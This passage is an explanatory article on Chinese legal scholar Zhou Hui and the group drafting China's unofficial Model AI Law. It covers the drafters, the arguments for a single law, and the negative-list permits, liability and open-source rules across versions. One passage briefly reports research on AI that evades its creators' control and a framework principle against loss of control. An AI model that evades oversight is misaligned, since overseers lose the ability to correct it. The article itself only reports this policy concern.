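# Zhou Hui and the drafters of China's Model AI Law

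## Who wrote the Model AI Law, and how was the group organized?

The Model AI Law (人工智能示范法) is an unofficial draft of a national law on artificial intelligence for China. Zhou Hui (周辉), a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), leads the group that writes and revises it. Version 1.0 came out in August 2023, version 2.0 in April 2024 and version 3.0 in June 2025. In November 2026 China still had no single law covering AI as a whole, though the government had said it would speed up work on one.

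Zhou works at the Institute of Law of CASS, a state research academy. Scholars there study policy and advise on it, but they do not legislate. They can write an expert draft (专家建议稿), a complete bill that they offer to lawmakers, who are free to use it as a reference or ignore it.

### Where an expert draft fits in Chinese lawmaking

Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe four tiers of Chinese law in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*. The highest tier is laws from the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, and from its Standing Committee, the smaller body that does most of the legislating between the NPC's yearly sessions. The second is administrative regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet. The third is rules from individual ministries, agencies and local governments, and the lowest is "normative documents" such as official opinions and guidelines.

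A law on a subject like AI usually starts in the State Council, which prepares a bill and submits it to the Standing Committee for debate and a vote. Both bodies publish yearly plans of the bills they mean to work on. The State Council had put an AI law on its 2023 plan before Zhou's group published anything.

Scholars tend to get involved in lawmaking early, before an official text exists. Their influence varies widely, as Webster and Zhou explain in *Forum*, a set of expert comments from Stanford University's DigiChina project. (This is Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, not Zhou Hui.) Some scholars' drafts feed directly into legislative work and visibly shape the bill that the NPC releases for public comment, while others have no effect. In the early 2000s a government office asked a team of scholars to work on a privacy law, and the team produced a draft in 2005. The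 effort then stalled for years. By the time officials resumed it, technology and law had changed so much that little of the 2005 text survives in the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in 2021.

Wang and colleagues describe the same history more favorably, citing the privacy law as a case where experts substantially shaped legislation. The two accounts may not conflict, since a scholar can have a lot of influence as an adviser even if his earlier draft is shelved. But because drafts can be shelved, a published expert draft alone is weak evidence of what the eventual law will contain.

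When version 1.0 appeared, all of China's AI-specific rules sat in the lower tiers. Three sets came from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and each dealt with one kind of technology:

- The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover news feeds, short video, search rankings and online shopping. A guide for companies by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, sums up the main duties. Services must let users switch off personalized recommendations, and they may not use what they know of a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices. Those able to sway public opinion or mobilize people must also register their algorithms and carry out a security assessment.
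- The rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023. They apply to services that generate text, voices, music, images or virtual people, and they extend the duty to register to firms that only supply the underlying technology.
- The rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Certain providers have to register with the regulator before they offer a service in China.

A few local governments, Shanghai's and Shenzhen's among them, had regulations of their own, mostly meant to promote the local industry.

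### Zhou Hui before the Model AI Law

Zhou is deputy director of the Institute of Law's research office for cyber and information law (网络与信息法研究室). He held that post when version 1.0 came out and still held it in December 2024, when he lectured on AI legislation at Nanchang University. The university's report on the lecture, *中国社会科学院法学院周辉副教授莅临南昌大学法学院开展“人工智能立法：全球治理与中国方案”主题讲座* (唐, 2025), gives his academic rank as associate research fellow. It adds that he is an associate professor at the law school of the academy's university, where he supervises master's students. The project's leader is therefore a mid-career academic, not a government official, though his titles don't show what access he has to officials.

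Zhou was working on AI governance before the boom that followed ChatGPT. In 2021 the China Social Sciences Press published *人工智能治理：场景、原则与规则* ("AI Governance: Scenarios, Principles and Rules"), which he wrote with Xu Jiujiu, Zhu Yue and others. Other legal scholars use the book. Yang Jianjun of the Northwest University of Political Science and Law, for example, draws on it for a list of what "AI safety" should include, from technical robustness to the absence of malicious intent. Yang's list appears in *人工智能法* (杨, 张 and colleagues, 2024), a group of short essays on AI legislation in a Beijing university journal. Zhou contributed an essay on version 2.0 to the same group.

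Both of the book's named co-authors also helped draft version 3.0, so at least three members of the group had been writing about AI governance together for about two years before they produced a bill.

### The CASS project

Version 1.0 was published under the name of a research project that Zhou chaired. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) gives the project's full title, which describes it as a CASS "major national condition research project" investigating the state of China's system for AI ethics review and regulation. Ethics review here means vetting research and products for ethical risk before they go ahead. Judging by its title, the project surveyed how well that vetting and the surrounding regulation worked, and the bill grew out of the survey.

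The Model AI Law had a different origin from the 2005 privacy draft, which began with a request from a government office. Webster and Zhou mention no such request for the Model AI Law, and they call its connection to any eventual statute uncertain.

Zhou told the students in Nanchang that ethics review was too abstract and too dependent on individual cases, that leading companies had too little practical guidance, and that the experts involved were not yet representative or neutral enough.

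The group planned from the start to revise its draft. An explanatory note accompanying version 1.0 described the text as a reference for legislative work and said a version 2.0 would follow. In a short account in 杨 and colleagues, Zhou credits the new version to new developments in AI governance and to repeated discussions with people from many parts of society, whom he does not name. He also writes that a "drafting expert group" reached views collectively, for instance on why the law should avoid sorting AI into vaguely defined tiers of risk. Little else is known about how the group worked. Its budget and who wrote which chapter remain unknown.

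In the same set of essays, Zheng Zhifeng, a professor at the Southwest University of Political Science and Law, writes that CASS took the lead on the Model AI Law. Seven universities, led by the China University of Political Science and Law, jointly wrote the rival expert draft then in circulation, the Scholars' Draft (学者建议稿) of March 2024. "Took the lead" implies that CASS had partners, and the names on version 3.0 confirm this.

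### The thirty names on version 3.0

The fullest list of members is in the entry for *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, on Zenodo, an open online research repository. It lists 30 "creators", with Zhou first and the other 29 alphabetically by surname, so the order shows only who led. The entry is for a multilingual edition, so some of the 30 may have translated the law rather than drafted it.

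The entry gives no employers. Other sources help identify employers for seven of the people listed, mostly by matching names. Five of the seven were identified through the paper by Wang and colleagues, whose authors all appear to be on the list. Another, Fu Hongyu, spoke on data security at the University of Hong Kong's *Regulating Generative Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2023), which printed Fu's biography.

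| Name on the 3.0 list | Post | As of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou Hui | Deputy director, office for cyber and information law, CASS Institute of Law | December 2024 | 唐 |
| Zhu Yue | Assistant professor, Tongji University Law School | Late 2024 | Wang and colleagues |
| Di Xingsi | Assistant professor, Guangzhou University Law School | Late 2024 | Wang and colleagues |
| Wang Wei (probably Wayne Wei Wang) | Doctoral candidate in law, University of Hong Kong | Late 2024 | Wang and colleagues |
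| Wang Xiang | National Information Center and a customs laboratory for trade IT standards | Late 2024 | Wang and colleagues |
| Zhu Lingfeng | Data protection officer, Dreamsmart Group | Late 2024 | Wang and colleagues |
| Fu Hongyu | Deputy director of the digital economy center, Alibaba's research institute | December 2023 | University of Hong Kong |

Of the seven, one is from CASS, three are from universities, two are from companies and one is from state technical bodies. None works at a law firm or a news organization. Some may have changed jobs before June 2025.

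The affiliations of the other 23 people on the entry, none of whom are in the table, are not established. The 23 include Xu Jiujiu, who co-wrote the 2021 book with Zhou, and Cao Yanlin, who is listed directly after Zhou. The proportions in the table are a poor guide to the whole group because so many people are missing and most of the seven included come from a single paper.

The table shows that the group reached well beyond CASS and universities. Fu's employer, Alibaba, develops large AI models, so a law of this kind would bind it. Fu is also a former associate professor of law who has practised in both China and the United States, and drafters would obviously want industry experience. Still, at least two people on the list had company jobs, which is relevant to the proposals on company duties and liability.

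The drafting group overlaps with Wang and colleagues, whose paper is one of the more detailed comparisons in English of the Model AI Law with the Scholars' Draft. Readers could easily mistake the paper for outside commentary. It does not flatter the Model AI Law, though, and describes it as more centralized and precautionary than the Scholars' Draft, and less flexible.

It is hard to tell how much the membership changed between 2023 and 2025 without a matching list for version 1.0. Zhou was a member in both years, and Wang Jun probably was too. In 2023, Johanna Costigan, a writer who contributed to the forum by Webster and Zhou, named Wang as an author and quoted her view that clear obligations would be good for business.

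### The releases

According to Wang and colleagues, the first version came out on 15 August 2023, the day the generative AI rules took effect. Beijing Normal University's *China Released the First “Demonstration Artificial Intelligence Law 1.0(Expert Draft)”* puts it a day later. The earlier date is probably more reliable because it comes from people who were on the drafters' list by 2025.

Version 1.1 followed on 7 September, about three weeks later. The CASS research team again wrote it alone, judging by *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), a notice in which the law firm Akin told clients to expect further revisions.

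The group launched version 2.0 at a conference on AI governance and innovation on 16 April 2024, exactly a month after the Scholars' Draft appeared. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) lists the hosts as CASS, the Internet Society of China, Tsinghua, Tongji and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, and several others. Akin's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) goes further, saying that various legal institutes and universities published the draft jointly. Hosting a launch is a much smaller commitment than writing a bill, and of those universities only Tongji has a drafter in the table above. But the involvement of several well-known institutions gave the draft broader public backing than it had in 2023, when one academy's research team was behind it.

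Version 3.0 is the latest version known. Its multilingual edition on Zenodo is dated 28 June 2025, but the Chinese text may have circulated earlier. Version 3.0 is described in its Zenodo entry as the "second iteration" of the law, which looks like a leftover from the entry for 2.0, where the same phrase appears.

### Translations

People outside the drafting group produced the first English translation, which Concordia AI organized within weeks of the release of version 1.0. Kwan Yee Ng and Jason Zhou edited it, with contributions from Ben Murphy, Rogier Creemers and Hunter Dorwart. DigiChina posted it as a guest translation without checking its accuracy. Jason Zhou and Dorwart also wrote comments for the accompanying forum, so some of the earliest English-language analysis came from people who had worked on the translation.

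The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both safety (a system does not fail or cause harm) and security (protection against attack or threats to the state), so the draft's translators often wrote "safety/security".

From version 2.0 on, the group took charge of presenting its work abroad. At the April 2024 launch it announced translations into English, French and Spanish. Global Times reported that these were meant to improve international collaboration on AI governance and to help China learn from other countries' experience. According to the Zenodo entry for *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024), the edition was also meant to clarify Chinese legal terms and institutions for readers used to different ones, and to give companies some idea of what compliance might involve.

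By version 3.0, the group had become more ambitious. Zhou and colleagues present the draft as a contribution to global AI governance in its own right and invite readers to consider how one country's drafting experiments might shape international rules.

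## Why do Zhou and his colleagues want one comprehensive AI law?

Zhou made his case for legislation in a May 2024 essay in the collection by 杨 and colleagues. He expects AI to speed up economic growth, but he also thinks it brings new risks to network security, data security and personal information, and challenges the existing system of ethics and supervision. He therefore wants a law that controls the risks and gives AI development legal backing and resources.

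He criticizes the current rules only briefly. He writes that the internet regulator's rules, the local regulations and a set of trial measures on ethics review are limited in what they cover and in how they let the state regulate, because they all rank low in the legal order. He doesn't explain why low rank has this effect, which depends on China's general laws about who may make which rules.

### Why legal rank matters

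Under the Legislation Law, a ministry may not impose new duties on companies, or widen its own powers, without a basis in a statute or an act of the State Council. The internet regulator therefore tied its AI rules to existing statutes on cybersecurity, data and privacy. This helps explain why the rules are narrow. Han Xuzhi of the East China University of Political Science and Law, another contributor to the collection, points out that the regulator's remit covers only AI services. Han thinks a law should also cover products, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. The generative AI rules also leave out models that a company builds but does not offer to the public in China, while Zhou's law would cover research and development.

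China's rules still have some gaps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates how far they cover each part of an AI system. It gives them three points for a system's output but none for agents, which carry out tasks on their own. But it also describes China as the only country it compares that has made rules for each generation of the technology as it arrived. Low-ranking rules are quick to write, which is an advantage over the statute Zhou wants.

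A regulation's legal rank also limits the penalties it can set. Where no higher law sets a penalty, the Administrative Penalties Law allows a ministry only warnings, public criticism and fines, which the State Council capped in 2021 at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) in most cases. Version 1.0 of the Model AI Law, in DigiChina's translation, has fines of up to 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue for serious violations. A ministry can still use the heavier penalties in existing statutes when a company breaks those too, so the cap matters most for new AI duties that those statutes don't cover.

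Permits are a clearer case, because under the Administrative Licensing Law a ministry cannot create a permit, though it can fill in the details of one that a higher law has created. The internet regulator therefore has no power to introduce the group's central proposal, a negative list of AI products and services that need a permit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) explains that generative AI providers who have to register must also pass a security assessment before release. That requirement is close to a permit, so the practical difference between the current rules and a permit system may be smaller than it sounds.

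A ministry also cannot set up a national agency with authority over other ministries, like the National AI Office in version 1.0, or make exceptions to a statute. The limit on exceptions affects AI companies directly, because Zhou wants lighter privacy duties for developers of foundation models and new copyright rules for training data. Under the copyright and privacy statutes, only another statute or a State Council regulation can add copyright exceptions or new grounds for using data without consent.

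Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, reports in the same collection that Chinese companies train their large models mostly on foreign open-source datasets. Intellectual property rules make it hard to pool better Chinese material, such as the academic papers in the CNKI database.

But the State Council could do nearly all of this by regulation, and the legislature could do the rest by amending existing laws. Zhou's point about rank is a good reason to give AI rules greater legal force, but a weaker reason to put them all in one law.

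The legislature has made one such amendment since Zhou wrote. According to *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (Cao, 2026), the revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, supports basic AI research and calls for better ethics rules, closer monitoring of risks and stronger oversight. A national statute now covers AI, though the new text is general and creates no permits.

A higher legal rank doesn't guarantee enforcement either. The privacy statute already restricts automated decisions that harm people, but in 2023 the lawyer Hunter Dorwart wrote in Webster and Zhou's forum that he knew of no case of regulators enforcing those provisions.

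### Predictable rules for companies

Zhou's stronger argument for a single law is predictability. He wants companies to know in advance what regulators will require of them. He therefore opposes vague risk tiers, which would leave companies unsure of their position and raise compliance costs. He wants one lead regulator for the same reason. Chinese lawyers call it "nine dragons governing the water" when several agencies claim the same subject and a company has to satisfy them all.

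Some evidence suggests that this is a real problem. Cheng writes that companies commonly struggle to tell legal duties from ethical ones, and to see how evaluating large models relates to ethics review, since the two partly overlap. Wang Yi, who also works at Zhou's institute, argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) that China's scattered rules leave some matters unregulated and regulate others twice. Wang wants a dedicated AI law too, with public trust as its main purpose.

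Wang Jun, the drafter who thinks clear duties are good for business, also makes an argument about trust. Costigan reports in the forum that Wang believes consumers' distrust of AI limits how far the industry can grow. On this view, regulation helps companies sell AI because customers know that someone is accountable for it. The argument is plausible, but it depends on customers noticing the new duties and regulators enforcing them.

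It also assumes that the law would make the duties clear. Two other contributors to the forum, Jason Zhou and Mingli Shi, pointed out that version 1.0 left open what would go on the negative list. Shi added that a long or vague list could itself hold back the technology.

Shi also doubted that a statute would resolve the overlap among regulators. The privacy law authorizes the internet regulator to coordinate other agencies, yet supervision of privacy was still split among the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police ministry and others. Shi thought a new AI agency would need its own powers to investigate and enforce, and that lawmakers would have to limit the powers of existing agencies. A single law could do both, but the agencies that stand to lose authority have reason to resist.

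### Development and safety

Zhou believes that supporting AI is as much the law's job as restricting it. In the 2024 essay, he asks for the law to tolerate honest mistakes in innovation, for more public computing power and data, and for the government to buy AI. He would also give developers tax credits for spending on safety, so the two aims do not always conflict.

On safety, he would make human autonomy one of the law's opening principles and extend safety duties across an AI system's whole life. Version 1.0 is more concrete about what human control might mean. It requires that people always be able to supervise and control AI, and that providers of anything on the negative list ensure a person can step in or take over while the system is running.

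Zhou also calls for special provisions on high-risk AI and the development of foundation models, because he thinks general duties are not enough for either. Version 1.0 had already proposed that foundation model developers set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise their work.

The essay does not mention AI escaping human control or people using it to cause mass deaths. Jason Zhou reads the draft's provisions on foundation models and human control as a sign that Chinese and foreign experts are coming to share some concerns about the most advanced AI, but Zhou Hui may have had more ordinary failures in mind.

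Zhu Yue, one of the drafters of version 3.0, has since gone further as a co-author of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, which discusses AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction and AI that evades its creators' control. The paper recommends that regulators require tests for such risks and that developers commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Official guidance has moved in the same direction. The 2025 update of a government-backed AI safety framework made preventing loss of control one of its principles. None of this is evidence of what Zhou himself thinks about catastrophic risk.

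Zhou Hui seems to have kept broadly the same priorities between 2023 and 2026, though his emphasis varies. The explanatory note to version 1.0, as Jason Zhou describes it, presented the negative list as a balance between safety and development, with safety as the bottom line. In the 2024 essay, Zhou Hui discusses development before risk, and much of what he calls innovative in version 2.0 is help for the industry. But he still calls safety the bottom line, and writes that development and safety reinforce each other.

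In a December 2025 article, Zhou called a sound legal framework a "safety valve" for AI's healthy development and warned that without one, the technology's potential could turn into a risk. A few weeks later, commenting on the recommendations for China's next five-year plan, he described AI as a driver of industrial upgrading that needs a supportive legal environment. Cao reports both remarks.

These statements don't show a clear change. The 2024 essay gives more space to development, and the "safety valve" image gives more weight to safety, but Zhou mentions both aims every time. The pairing is also standard in Chinese official language, so it is weak evidence of which he would choose if they conflicted. Zhou doesn't ask for a single AI law in the remarks that Cao reports. In that article, Zhang Yi, a member of China's top political advisory body, demands one, complaining that the current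 rules are scattered and leave questions such as liability for self-driving car accidents unsettled.

### Is it too early?

Few of Zhou's critics reject a comprehensive law permanently, but most think China should wait to pass one. Zhi Zhenfeng, a research fellow at Zhou's own institute, made this case in an interview with the newspaper Legal Daily, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (July 2026). He wants China to keep making rules field by field and pass a unified law when conditions are ripe. He argues that small, quick rules have already dealt with problems such as the abuse of facial recognition, and that AI differs so much from one industry to another that a law covering everything might end up as a set of empty principles. Meanwhile, national lawmakers could learn from court cases and local experiments.

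Zhi would have China legislate once lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how the existing rules work in practice. These conditions are sensible, but he gives no way to tell when China has met them. AI is changing so fast that lawmakers could always claim to need more time.

It is also unclear how much lawmakers can learn from the local experiments. Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) presents local AI legislation as preparing the way for later rules on AI safety. But when Wang and colleagues looked at local regulations in late 2024, they found that these mostly repeated existing provisions without creating new legal norms. Newer local rules may go further.

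Zhi and Zhou agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Zhi also wants to eventually raise the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment to a higher legal rank, so that they carry more authority and are easier to enforce. He names data, intellectual property and liability as gaps, and Zhou's group has proposals on all three. Wang and colleagues, whose group overlaps with the drafting group, in turn recommend legislating in phases and building on local trials and industry rules.

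Other scholars hold views similar to Zhi's. Zhang Linghan, who led the rival Scholars' Draft, wrote in China Daily in April 2026 that good governance may depend less on "a unified grand design" than on responding to new risks and refining the tools. Zhang still expects China to move toward a more comprehensive law. Yao Xu of Fudan University favors legislating in small, fast steps, because the wider effects of a new technology can take about ten years to show (Southern People Weekly, *Yao Xu*, 2026).

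Zhou's 2024 essay predates these objections but contains an answer to them. He argues that lawmakers should settle the questions they have studied enough. Where it is too early to decide, they should state the general direction and leave room for later rules. In the same collection, Zheng Zhifeng similarly argues that an AI law could leave disputed matters such as property rights in data to later legislation, since even China's Civil Code leaves a great deal open.

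This answers Zhi's point about differences between industries fairly well, since a general law could set common duties while separate rules handle self-driving cars or medical AI. It is a weaker answer to his worry about empty principles. It is also in some tension with Zhou's promise of predictability, because the more the law leaves open, the less companies can learn from it about what they must do.

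The negative list is an example. The regulator would update it regularly, which would keep the law current, but companies would have to check the regulator's list rather than the law to learn whether they need a permit. Version 1.0 reduces the uncertainty a little by requiring the regulator to publish the first list at least six months before the law takes effect.

Zhou also expects lawmakers to keep revising the law as theory and practice develop. His group can easily revise its own draft, and released version 2.0 eight months after version 1.0. The legislature is much slower. It passed the Cybersecurity Law in 2016 and didn't amend it until 2025, so a mistake in an AI law could last for years.

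A harder problem for Zhou comes from Mei Xiaying of the University of International Business and Economics, who argues in *人工智能立法的基本问题* (2025) that the time for a unified law has not fully come. This is partly because lawmakers are still changing how they think about the subject, and partly because law responds to technology late and only to a limited extent. A unified law for a new field also has to offer something new and systematic, and in Mei's view, current ideas about making algorithms transparent, accountable and explainable do not yet form a coherent theory. They may not until researchers can see inside the "black box" of deep learning.

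Transparency and explainability are among the principles Zhou would settle now, so leaving the details for later does not answer Mei's objection. The drafters anticipated part of the difficulty by making the standard for an adequate explanation in version 1.0 depend partly on the industry's level of technology. That makes the duty more realistic, but it doesn't supply the missing theory. On human control, however, Mei thinks the law cannot yet fully define the relationship between people and machines, but already holds that humans should lead it and that their interests should come first. Zhou's group took a similar position in its opening chapter in 2023.

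## What rules did the group propose, and what did it change?

Version 1.0 is a complete bill of 73 articles. In DigiChina's translation, it begins with principles and support for the industry, then covers permits, the duties of developers and providers, the regulator's powers, and penalties. Zhou Hui recommends nearly the same order in his 2024 essay on version 2.0, and the negative list is still central to version 3.0. Most of the known changes since 2023 make the law easier on companies.

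### The negative list

Article 23 requires a permit for anything on the negative list and only filing for everything else. China already controls market entry in a similar way, with a national list of industries that are closed or need approval.

Companies can apply for a permit for the listed AI products, so Johanna Costigan's description of them as "off-limits" in Webster and Zhou's forum is too strong. But Article 59 does use the list as a sanction. If a foreign organization's AI activities harm China's security, its public interest or its citizens' rights, the regulator can put the organization on the list and restrict or ban its AI in China.

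When drawing up the list, the regulator has to weigh how important a kind of AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked it, tampered with it or used it illegally. The drafters took this test almost word for word from the Data Security Law, which uses it to classify data. It suits AI less well, because a medical system can hurt patients through its own mistakes, and the test doesn't clearly cover that.

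To get a permit, an applicant must be a legal entity established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge, so a foreign company would have to work through a Chinese subsidiary. The applicant also needs specialist staff, an ethics review system and emergency procedures (Article 25). The regulator has 10 working days to check the papers and 45 days to decide, both counted from the day it accepts the application. It can extend the decision period by 10 days, so a complete application should take at most 55 days.

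A permit holder must apply again if a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changes the risks (Article 29). A product whose model changes every few months could therefore need many applications. A company also needs the permit before it starts research, yet the first application must include a safety assessment and summaries of technical logs, which the company can hardly produce for a system it hasn't built.

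### Why a list and not risk classes?

The choice follows from Zhou Hui's wish for predictable rules. In his 2024 essay, he links the danger of vague risk classes to how quickly AI changes. Under graded classes, a company may have to work out from general criteria where its product belongs, whereas with a list the regulator decides what is covered and the company can look it up.

In practice the two approaches overlap. The EU's AI Act, the best-known graded law, identifies many of its high-risk uses by listing them. Jason Zhou saw some resemblance between it and version 1.0. The Chinese regulator would still have to judge how dangerous each kind of AI is.

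One weakness of a list is that a dangerous new kind of product stays off it until the regulator adds it. Version 1.0 partly addresses this by letting the regulator order a company to suspend activities the regulator believes may cause harm (Article 54), and by requiring a separate review of anything that may affect national security (Article 52).

Jason Zhou and Mingli Shi complained that version 1.0 left the list's contents open. That is mostly fair, since the criteria in Article 23 are too general for a company to learn much from. The revisions don't seem to have resolved this. Zhou Hui's essay separates permits from filing more sharply but gives no example of a listed product. Zhou Hui and colleagues call the permit system in version 3.0 "risk-calibrated", but their summary gives no examples either.

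### A small company launches a chatbot

Under version 1.0, a company with ten employees that builds a customer-service chatbot on another firm's model can launch it without approval, as long as such chatbots are not on the negative list. The company has to test the chatbot for security before launch, set up a risk management system, and tell users that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious.

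It then has 10 working days after launch to file its contact details, the product's name and use, the types of algorithm involved and a safety self-assessment (Article 44). The regulator has another 30 working days to issue a filing number, so the chatbot could run for about eight weeks before the number arrives.

After that, the company must audit its data, models and outputs at least every two years. If it shuts the chatbot down, it must announce this 30 working days ahead and later delete users' personal information. If it never files, the regulator can order it to file and suspend the service. A company that still refuses faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000). These duties apply to companies of any size.

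Version 2.0 requires less of such a company. According to Zhou's essay, providers outside the list have to file only once they reach a certain number of users, though he gives no figure. The company would not have to file while it had few users. If its chatbot became popular, the company would have to file, but it still wouldn't need approval before launch. Zhou adds that pure research needs no filing. This is more a clarification than a change, because Article 44 of version 1.0 already applied only to providers.

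The threshold mostly reduces paperwork, since Zhou still wants general duties such as fairness, explainability and ethics review. The number of users is also only a rough measure of danger, because a chatbot that advises a few hundred doctors could do more harm than a popular one that writes birthday greetings.

Much would depend on how officials handle the filings. McLellan, Leung and Qu (2024), in *Regulating AI in China*, report that regulators treat the existing registration of generative AI more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they are satisfied that a model is safe. Article 45 of version 1.0 leaves less room for this, because the regulator should accept complete papers within 30 working days. But the existing procedure is also called filing, so officials could turn the new one into licensing as well.

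Version 3.0 keeps both permits and registration. It is unclear whether it also keeps the user threshold.

### Foundation models and human control

Article 43 of version 1.0 gives developers of foundation models extra duties. Besides setting up the outside supervisory body, they must manage risks to national security, the public and individuals, and publish a yearly social responsibility report. They must also write fair rules for companies that build on their models and stop serving any that seriously break the law.

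The drafters again adapted an existing law, the Personal Information Protection Law, which puts very similar duties on large internet platforms, including the requirement for an outside body. Zhou sees foundation models as platforms too. In a later paper, *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* (2024), he describes them as a new generation of infrastructure that can pass risks on to the products built on it. He also thinks the companies running them are biased toward their own interests, and that their governance bodies lack authority and are not representative enough.

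A mostly external body is a sensible response to the bias. But version 1.0 doesn't specify who chooses the members or whether the developer must follow their advice, so the body could be as weak as the ones Zhou criticizes.

The privacy law limits these duties to important platforms with a very large number of users. Article 43 has no such limit, and Jason Zhou pointed out that version 1.0 never defines a foundation model. Read literally, Article 43 would require a university lab that trains a small general-purpose model to set up an outside supervisory body.

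The principle of human control in Article 4 covers all AI, but the specific duty in Article 50 to let a person step in or take over binds only providers on the negative list. The developer of a powerful foundation model that isn't listed would have no equivalent duty.

### The National AI Office

Article 12 makes a National AI Office responsible for both the development and the management of AI. The two jobs could conflict, since the office would regulate an industry it is also supposed to promote.

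Version 1.0 already gave the office most of the powers Shi thought it would need. It could write rules, organize audits, investigate violations, summon companies and fine them. Shi also wanted to limit the powers of existing agencies, but the draft did not do this. Article 12 only called for other departments, including military ones, to cooperate within their existing responsibilities.

Qiheng Chen, another contributor to Webster and Zhou's forum, thought that nobody could clearly define the limits of the new regulator's powers without first working out which harms from AI existing laws can't deal with. Zhou's essay doesn't answer that question. He writes that version 2.0 sets out the regulator's duties more systematically, and he suggests rules for joint supervision, which implies that other agencies would keep a role.

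Version 2.0 also has the regulator set up an expert committee to study AI ethics and guide ethics reviews. Jason Zhou had complained that version 1.0 didn't explain how the negative list related to the science ministry's ethics reviews. The committee could help connect the two, but it could also add to the overlap. The science ministry already has an advisory committee on AI governance, according to McLellan and colleagues.

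### Open source and training data

Chen's other main complaint was that version 1.0 did not treat open-source models differently. Developers publish these models for others to use and adapt. Chen pointed out that some come from researchers who can't afford ongoing compliance work, and that open-source models put competitive pressure on dominant firms, which usually keep their best models private. Version 1.0 encouraged open-source platforms and communities (Article 16) but did not exempt anyone from its duties.

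The group answered this criticism more clearly than any other from 2023. Under version 2.0, those who offer free and open-source AI can, in certain conditions, have their liability reduced or waived. Zhou's essay also proposes special compliance guidance, open-source foundations and government purchases of open-source products that meet national standards.

The effect of the relief depends heavily on its conditions, which the essay doesn't specify. A large company can also give away a powerful model, and people harmed by products built on it might then have fewer companies to claim against.

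On copyright, version 1.0 contained only a promise to explore rules suited to AI. Version 2.0 calls for a statutory licence, fair use or both, and leaves the choice open. Under a statutory licence, a developer can train a model on copyrighted work without permission but has to pay the author. Under fair use, the developer needs no permission and pays nothing. Global Times reported that the new version also has rules on protecting AI output and on deciding when that output infringes someone else's rights.

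The group may have moved closer to fair use since then. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (April 2025) describes an updated academic draft that would clarify fair use for training open-source foundation models. The report's summary doesn't name the draft, but the draft could be an early text of version 3.0, which came out in June and also has a safe harbour.

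Version 2.0 adds two incentives. One is the tax credit for safety spending, where version 1.0 offered public funds and computing power but no tax relief. The other is a set of special AI zones, where the host city would have more freedom to govern AI as long as the national legal system stayed uniform. Version 1.0 had only a regulatory sandbox, in which selected companies could test products with adjusted duties and lighter liability (Article 56).

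MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that the drafters of version 2.0 came from 20 academies and universities and one company. This broader group may help explain the longer list of support measures, though Zhou doesn't say who proposed which measures.

### Penalties and liability

The maximum fine in version 1.0 (Article 61) is close to the one in the privacy law. Both set a fixed amount of 50 million yuan (about $7 million), but the share of revenue is 4% in version 1.0 and 5% in the privacy law. Version 1.0 also lets companies with an effective compliance program avoid punishment (Article 69).

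The penalty articles appear to contain numbering mistakes. Article 61 sets penalties for violating Articles 34 to 51. That range omits the duty to test for security in Article 33 and includes the regulator's own duties in Article 51. Article 63, which penalizes working without a permit, cites an article about asking the regulator for explanations.

A more serious gap in Article 63 is that the fine for working without a permit is up to 4% of the previous year's revenue, with no fixed amount as an alternative. A new company with no revenue could build a listed system without a permit and owe no fine under that article, although the regulator could order it to stop.

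Under Article 66 of version 1.0, if AI harms someone and the developer or provider has neglected its duties under the law, the company must pay damages unless it proves it was not at fault. Later versions soften this rule. Version 2.0 protects those who acted with due diligence, and version 3.0 has a safe harbour for generative AI.

In internet law, a safe harbour typically protects a platform from liability for what its users upload if it removes infringing material once someone reports it. Generative AI is a harder case because the provider's own system produces the material. Zhou and colleagues justify the safe harbour mainly by cases where it is unclear what caused the harm or who was responsible. Such uncertainty is a real problem when several companies contribute to one product, but a broad safe harbour could leave the victim without compensation.

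Cheng Ying had already recommended a safe harbour based on notice and removal, in the same 2024 collection as Zhou's essay. Cheng also wanted simpler filing and help with testing fees for small companies. Version 3.0 supports small firms too, through measures including tax incentives and third-party evaluation.

Version 3.0 adds protection for whistleblowers and clauses on users' rights. Version 1.0 already let anyone report unlawful work on listed AI (Article 31) and let users demand an explanation when a product greatly affected their interests (Article 36), but it did not specifically protect employees who reported their employer. Such protection matters in a law that regulates research, because insiders may be the only ones who know that a company is building something without a permit.

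### Overlap with data law

Hunter Dorwart worried in 2023 about how companies would combine the new law with the data rules they already follow. The draft divides companies into developers and providers, while the privacy law separates those who decide how to use personal data from those who process it for them. Dorwart expected this difference to make it harder to divide liability in contracts. He also warned of overlapping filings and security assessments.

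The drafters often borrowed from the privacy law, which could make the duplication worse. A large platform that also develops a foundation model would need one outside body to supervise its handling of personal data and another to supervise its model, unless a single body could do both.

Version 2.0 removes some of the burden by exempting small providers from filing and reducing privacy duties for foundation model research. Neither change settles how the two sets of roles relate to each other. Version 3.0 proposes assessing whether new and existing legal instruments suit the changing technology and its risks. These assessments could reveal conflicts with data law, but lawmakers would still have to resolve them.

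## Have the drafts influenced China's lawmaking?

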